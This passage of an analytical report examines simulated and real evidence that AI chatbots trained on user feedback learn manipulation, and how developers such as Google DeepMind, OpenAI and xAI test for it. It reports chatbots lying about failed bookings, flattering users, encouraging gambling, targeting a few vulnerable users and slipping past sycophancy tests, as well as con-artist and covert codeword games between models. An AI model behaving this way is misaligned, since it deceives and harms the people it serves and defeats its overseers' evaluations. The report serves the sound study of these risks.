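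The study also shows how a fitted user model can give partly false reassurance. Developers of a real recommender can't observe people's tastes directly, so the researchers fitted a second user model to records of the simulated users' choices. They used it to train and evaluate recommenders, then checked the results against the original simulation. For a recommender trained only for long-term engagement, the fitted model estimated the total of the three kinds of value at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For one that also took the other tastes into account, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The fitted model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it made the manipulative one look about twice as good as it was.

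### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025, several months after the study by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update trained partly with a reward based on real users' ratings. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial separately. They included the new reward and changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

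OpenAI found that feedback from real people sometimes favors agreeable replies, which supports the claim that people can reward sycophancy. Users who tried the model before release reacted favorably, but this is weaker support because they may have liked other things about the update. The episode also shows that sycophantic behavior can reach a deployed product whose training includes such feedback.

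We can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI's account doesn't include a version of the model trained without it but with all the other changes. The account also doesn't measure how many users acted on the model's encouragement or came to harm. It doesn't mention the model targeting a vulnerable minority, but that omission is weak evidence against targeting, because average ratings from a small trial could easily miss it.

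The GPT-4o episode is a weaker test of the simulation than it first appears. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that harmful behavior can emerge, and they did not predict how often it would occur in real products. They also cite earlier studies that had found sycophancy in language models and suggested that human feedback contributes to it. Someone who had read only those studies could have predicted what happened to GPT-4o. The simulation's more distinctive results, such as lying about bookings and targeting a few users, do not appear in OpenAI's account. The main simulated runs also used user ratings as the only reward, while OpenAI combined them with other rewards.

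The simulation was more accurate about detection. OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the company released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Harmful chatbots in the simulation had also done well on standard tests, though for a different reason. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, whereas the simulation included sycophancy tests that failed to detect the problem. The simulated users' instructions did not determine how the chatbots would score on those tests, so this result was not simply built into the simulation.

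### Possible explanations and credible worlds

Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something could happen and how it did. Verreault-Julien (2018) calls these how-possibly and how-actually explanations, and argues that models only provide evidence for them. The therapy chatbot is good evidence for a how-possibly explanation of why a real chatbot might encourage someone's gambling. To show that a real chatbot actually did so for that reason, an investigator would need its training records, or a version of it trained without user ratings.

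*How to Explain How-Possibly* also distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how. If a trained chatbot began to encourage gambling and no one knew why, we would learn only that this can happen. In the simulation, we can also trace the mechanism by which approval from certain users makes certain replies more common, then ask whether each step would occur with people.

Economists face the same problem with models that leave out most of the world. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a board of 64 squares represent two groups of people. A coin moves if too few of its neighbors are of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. The board usually ends up sharply divided, even though the rule doesn't require any coin to be in the majority. Many readers conclude from this artificial board that mild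 preferences could also divide a real city.

Sugden argues that this last step is an inductive inference, like expecting one city to resemble others. It can't be a deduction, because the model's results hold only under the model's assumptions. We can have more confidence in the inference if the model describes a world that could be real. Its assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about causes in the real world, but they needn't match any particular place. If they seem arbitrary, readers may suspect that the modeler chose them to get a predetermined result. Sugden concedes that no one has really succeeded in justifying induction in general.

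The four settings meet this standard to different degrees. A booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, but real tools sometimes fail, and a customer who can't see the error is entirely credible. The constant failures make the simulation useless for estimating how often a real chatbot would lie, but they barely weaken the explanation of why it would. Users who like to hear that their politics are right are also credible. The advice setting is much less credible because it assumes that people who stop taking their medicine will enjoy the result. In the therapy setting, a person who wants approval for overspending is credible, but notes that plainly label the person gullible are less so.

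Sugden's analysis also shows how the GPT-4o episode changed the argument. Before it, someone could predict that real chatbots might become sycophantic, because user feedback produces sycophancy in a simulation and companies might train on user feedback. After it, training on user feedback and sycophancy had appeared together in a real product, so the simulation could help explain what had happened. That explanation is plausible, but other changes in the update may also have caused the sycophancy.

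### When different models agree

A result is more convincing if it doesn't depend on the details of one simulation. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommends studying a problem with several models that share a central assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to a similar result, he calls that result robust.

A quirk of one language model or training method is unlikely to explain why training finds manipulation that raises reward. Williams and colleagues found harmful behavior with both Llama and Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, and a different training method gave similar results in early experiments. The recommender study simulated its users with equations instead of language models, and its system also learned to influence them to raise its reward.

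But models can agree because they share a false assumption, and Levins gives an example. A standard equation for the growth of a population is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. This model and a quite different one for predators and prey both implied that a higher r leads to a smaller average population. Levins traced the agreement to a property that no one had intended. In both models, a high r speeds up growth when there is room, but it also speeds up the crash when there are too many animals, which may not happen in nature. The result can reverse if outside predators kill a fraction p of the population per unit of time. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

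The simulations of manipulation also share an assumption, though the researchers made it deliberately. Each includes users who respond to manipulation in a way that raises the system's reward. Adding more chatbots, training methods or settings can show what follows from this assumption, but not whether it is true. If real people reliably penalized a chatbot for encouraging their gambling, all the therapy simulations would be wrong.

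Philosophers disagree about how much weight robustness deserves. Orzack and Sober (1993) criticized Levins's 1966 paper in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, and Levins replied that his paper was about model building as a process, which their formal analysis had treated as static. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* later defended robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". For simulated manipulation, this seems right about the claim that training finds what users reward, but it is too generous to the claim that real people reward the same behavior, since the simulations provide no independent evidence of that.

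### Early warning or assumption returned as a result?

People who see these studies as early warnings can point out that waiting for proof from deployed systems means waiting until someone has been harmed. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They say only that such training could have contributed, and a few prominent cases can't show that it did. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who said after the GPT-4o episode that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

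A skeptic can object that the researchers told simulated users to reward approval of overspending, and then found that a chatbot trained on those users' ratings approved of overspending. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this objection, because their chatbot was more lenient when a larger share of the simulated users wanted validation.

The skeptic is right that showing people reward manipulation requires trials with people or records of real feedback. But the objection doesn't explain away how quickly training overcame the chatbot's safety training, the targeting of a few users, or the failure of filters and standard tests. Developers can use these results to decide what to check. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process, which would have made sense even without knowing how many users reward flattery. Banning all training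 on user feedback would lose much more, because such feedback also reveals real mistakes, and a simulation that assumes its users' weaknesses can't show that the ban would justify the loss.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement by replacing the instruction that a user wants approval with a model fitted to real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, removing the notes about gullibility, and repeating the training. If the chatbot still learned to encourage gambling, the skeptic could no longer attribute the result to the instructions. If it didn't, the warning would be weaker, although the fitted model might have had too few examples of vulnerable people to reproduce how they respond.

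## Simulated evidence in manipulation-risk assessments

Developers release chatbots before researchers settle such disagreements, and their safety documents show what evidence about manipulation they rely on. Google DeepMind measures how much its models sway people, xAI has its model play a word game against another model, and OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

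Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, so that severe harm could reasonably follow. A model that reaches a separate, lower alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

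Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with testing by outside evaluators. The earlier *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that, on the measure where the model had its largest effect, the odds that someone's beliefs changed were 3.6 times as high as without AI. For example, if 20% of people changed their beliefs without AI, about 47% would with it. Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum, and neither model reached the alert threshold.

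The method comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which used people as targets in one test and mostly a model in the other. To measure the effects of manipulation, the company recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a Gemini model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards. To measure how often Gemini tries to manipulate, the company counted the manipulative cues in its replies, both to these people and to a second chatbot playing a user who faced a decision.

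Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. But the two models' effects on people did not differ significantly, and Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on those effects. A company that relied only on cue counts from simulated conversations might have reported a growing danger. The human test covers misuse, where someone tells the model to persuade, but it doesn't show what a chatbot would learn to do if training rewarded it for users' approval.

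### OpenAI and the EU's code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models accompanies the AI Act. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarizes how the company meets the code and a Californian law. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives election interference as one example.

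OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other three risks (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) but none for manipulation. The company considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. The framework therefore specifies no test target for manipulation, human or simulated, and OpenAI evidently considers this compatible with the code.

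OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. Each model received a rating from low to critical in each category, and the company could release only models rated medium or lower. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The new framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

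Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm, which he finds unconvincing.

### Games between two models

GPT-4.5, the last model that OpenAI rated for persuasion before this change, was probably not far from the level that would have blocked its release. The *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, rates it medium, one grade below that level. The rating was based on two games in which the target was another model, GPT-4o.

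In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model tested, often by asking for only two or three dollars. OpenAI's research agent, deep research, collected the most money, 21% of the total available. Which model looked more manipulative therefore depended on whether the measure was how often it got paid or how much it collected.

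The instructions told GPT-4o to be rational about the money, which could make it less susceptible than a person. But GPT-4o had no use for the money and lost nothing by giving it away, which could make it more susceptible. We can't tell from the game which effect is larger. People might well agree to a small request too, so GPT-4.5's tactic could be a real risk.

In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The second model isn't told about the game until the end, when it has to guess the word. The first model wins only if the second has said the word and can't identify it. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o, and deep research won 24%. The game tests whether a model can steer a conversation covertly. But a person who mentions a crate while discussing a house move isn't harmed by saying the word, and the model hasn't necessarily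 bypassed their reasoning.

MakeMeSay was still in use in April 2026, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* reported it as the only test of harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI argues that a model that does poorly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion.

That conclusion holds only if success in the game correlates with success at influencing people. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 did far worse with a rational program than with people when the target's mental state was hidden from it. Grok's low score could likewise understate its ability to influence people. The score also can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 72%, because the opponents were different.

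### How far a result should change a belief

Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a chatbot has learned a tactic that works on people. Their simulator flags 80% of chatbots that have learned such a tactic and 40% of those that haven't. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 300 have learned one, and the simulator flags 240 of them. It also flags 280 of the other 700. A flag therefore raises the chance from 30% to 240 in 520, or about 46%. Of the 480 chatbots that the simulator does not flag, 60 have learned such a tactic, so a negative result lowers the chance to 12.5%.

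The same calculation works with odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (share of real effects flagged / share of unreal effects flagged)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 2, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86. A test that finds nearly every real effect can still have a ratio close to 1 if it also flags nearly everything else, as a very hard search of a flawed simulator may do. The table compares several invented tests, all starting from 30%:

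| Test | Flags if real | Flags if unreal | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Very hard search | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Artifacts screened out | 75% | 10% | 76% | 11% |
| Simulator lacks the weakness | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Trial on people | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |

Screening out simulator artifacts helps far more than searching harder, even though it also removes a few real effects. If the simulator lacks the weakness that a tactic exploits, a test that finds no manipulation doesn't show that the tactic would fail on real people.

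The rates in the table are made up, but the forum arguments that Chen and colleagues studied provide some real ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded people and 75% of those that had not. If a reply had a 30% chance of persuading people, Gemini's acceptance would raise that chance to only 32%. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%, so its acceptance would raise the chance from 30% to 38%. These were single arguments, not tactics learned in training, so the rates for manipulation could be better or worse.

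Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence when they share errors. If a second simulator has the same error rates as the original but makes its errors independently, a second positive result raises the chance from 46% to 63%. If the two share every error, they always agree, so the second result leaves the chance at 46%.

The 30% starting point is a judgment, and readers will disagree about it. After a positive result from the original simulator, someone who started at 10% should move to 18%, and someone who started at 60% should move to 75%. Researchers can't resolve that disagreement, but they can publish the information readers need to estimate the likelihood ratio.

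### What a report should state

Akbulut and colleagues describe standards for evaluating AI manipulation as still at an early stage. The calculation suggests what a report on simulated evidence should contain, besides which of the four claims it supports, from training finding a manipulative tactic to the tactic occurring in real products:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How researchers built the simulator: model, version, instructions, settings and data | Instructions that tell simulated users to reward a tactic make a positive result likely whether or not people would reward it |
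| How hard they searched: number of strategies, training runs and rounds, and how they chose the winner | A harder search finds more artifacts and exaggerates the winner's effect |
| Results with other simulators, and how those differ from the first | Failure elsewhere suggests an artifact; agreement counts for less if the simulators share errors |
| Known human effects that the simulator did and did not reproduce, including effects close to zero | These give a rough estimate of both rates in the likelihood ratio |
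| Trials on people, including trials of strategies that failed in simulation | These test for false alarms and for false reassurance |
| Human weaknesses the simulator is known to lack | A negative result says little about tactics that exploit them |

The report should include failed searches too. If researchers attack a simulator ten times and publish only the run in which they found a manipulative tactic, readers will think the simulator is easier to exploit than it is.

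OpenAI's account of MakeMePay covers part of the first two rows. It names the target, summarizes both models' instructions and reports that each comparison used 1,000 conversations. xAI names the opponent and gives the 15-turn limit. But neither company reports results for its game with a second target or with people, so readers have little basis for estimating a likelihood ratio. A second target, at least, would be easy to add, since UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay* is an open version of the game built so that other researchers can run it with different models.

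Reports on human trials need similar detail, because people in one place may not represent people elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the UK, the US and India. A report that gives only an average from one country leaves out susceptibilities, much as a simulator does.

### What each error costs

A false alarm wastes researchers' and developers' time. They may delay a useful product, remove a harmless behavior that users liked, or put participants through an unnecessary trial. People will also take the next warning less seriously. False reassurance mainly harms users, who are unknowingly exposed to manipulation that the simulation failed to detect, and the harm grows until someone notices.

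Let M be the harm that a precaution would prevent if the danger is real, F the cost of the precaution if it isn't, and p the probability that the danger is real. Taking the precaution is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that p has to exceed

F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the threshold is 10%. The developer should take the precaution even after a negative result from the original simulator, because that result still leaves a 12.5% chance of danger. If M and F are equal, the threshold is 50%, and even a positive result isn't enough to justify the precaution. The simulation changes the decision only if M is between about 1.2 and 7 times F. With the very hard search, this range narrows to between 2.2 and 4.7 times F, so in many cases the developer would make the same decision without the search.

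F depends on the precaution. Adding a test for sycophancy is a much smaller burden than withholding a model from the public, so the same evidence may justify the test but not the withholding. Google DeepMind reasons this way about protecting its models from theft. It recommends only moderately strict security for a model at the manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop fairly slowly, society could defend itself, and stricter measures would hold back innovation too much.

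That argument is more persuasive for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and rival politicians can expose, than for a companion chatbot that isolates its users. Nobody else sees a user's conversations with the chatbot, and slow harm can be harder to notice.

### Acting before there is evidence from people

Companies already take precautions against other dangers without proof that a model poses them. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it protects the model as if it might have. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. There is particular reason to treat manipulation the same way, because researchers can't ethically run the trials that would settle the most serious cases.

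Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI dropped persuasion because today's risks are ordinary and reversible, and he doubts they will stay that way. If they don't, a company that waits for clear harm before developing tests may not have good ones when it needs them. His argument supports continuing to study persuasion, but it doesn't show that a simulated result is accurate.

Critics of early action can point out that a rule based on which risks a company can't rule out needs a test that can rule some out. A simulator that lacks many human weaknesses can't show that any chatbot is safe, and a hard enough search will find a fault in almost every chatbot. Applied strictly, the rule would restrict them all, regardless of the simulation's results. There is also some evidence that laboratory studies exaggerate the danger, at least in politics, where Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion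 barely changed opinion.

Another argument supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI notes that the real influence operations it has detected often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which monitoring can observe but a short game between two models does not reproduce. However, monitoring can only detect manipulation after people have been exposed to it. Investigators of influence operations also look for people deliberately running them, so they could miss a chatbot that has learned from ratings to flatter lonely users, who may rate it highly.

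The case for early action is therefore stronger when the precaution is minor and easy to undo. Suppose a companion chatbot learns in simulation to plead with users who say goodbye. Its developer could stop rewarding longer conversations in training and give the chatbot a plain farewell before release. If the simulated result turned out to be a false alarm, users would have lost very little. Canceling the product would require evidence from real people, such as a trial of a mild version of the plea or records from an app that already uses such pleas.
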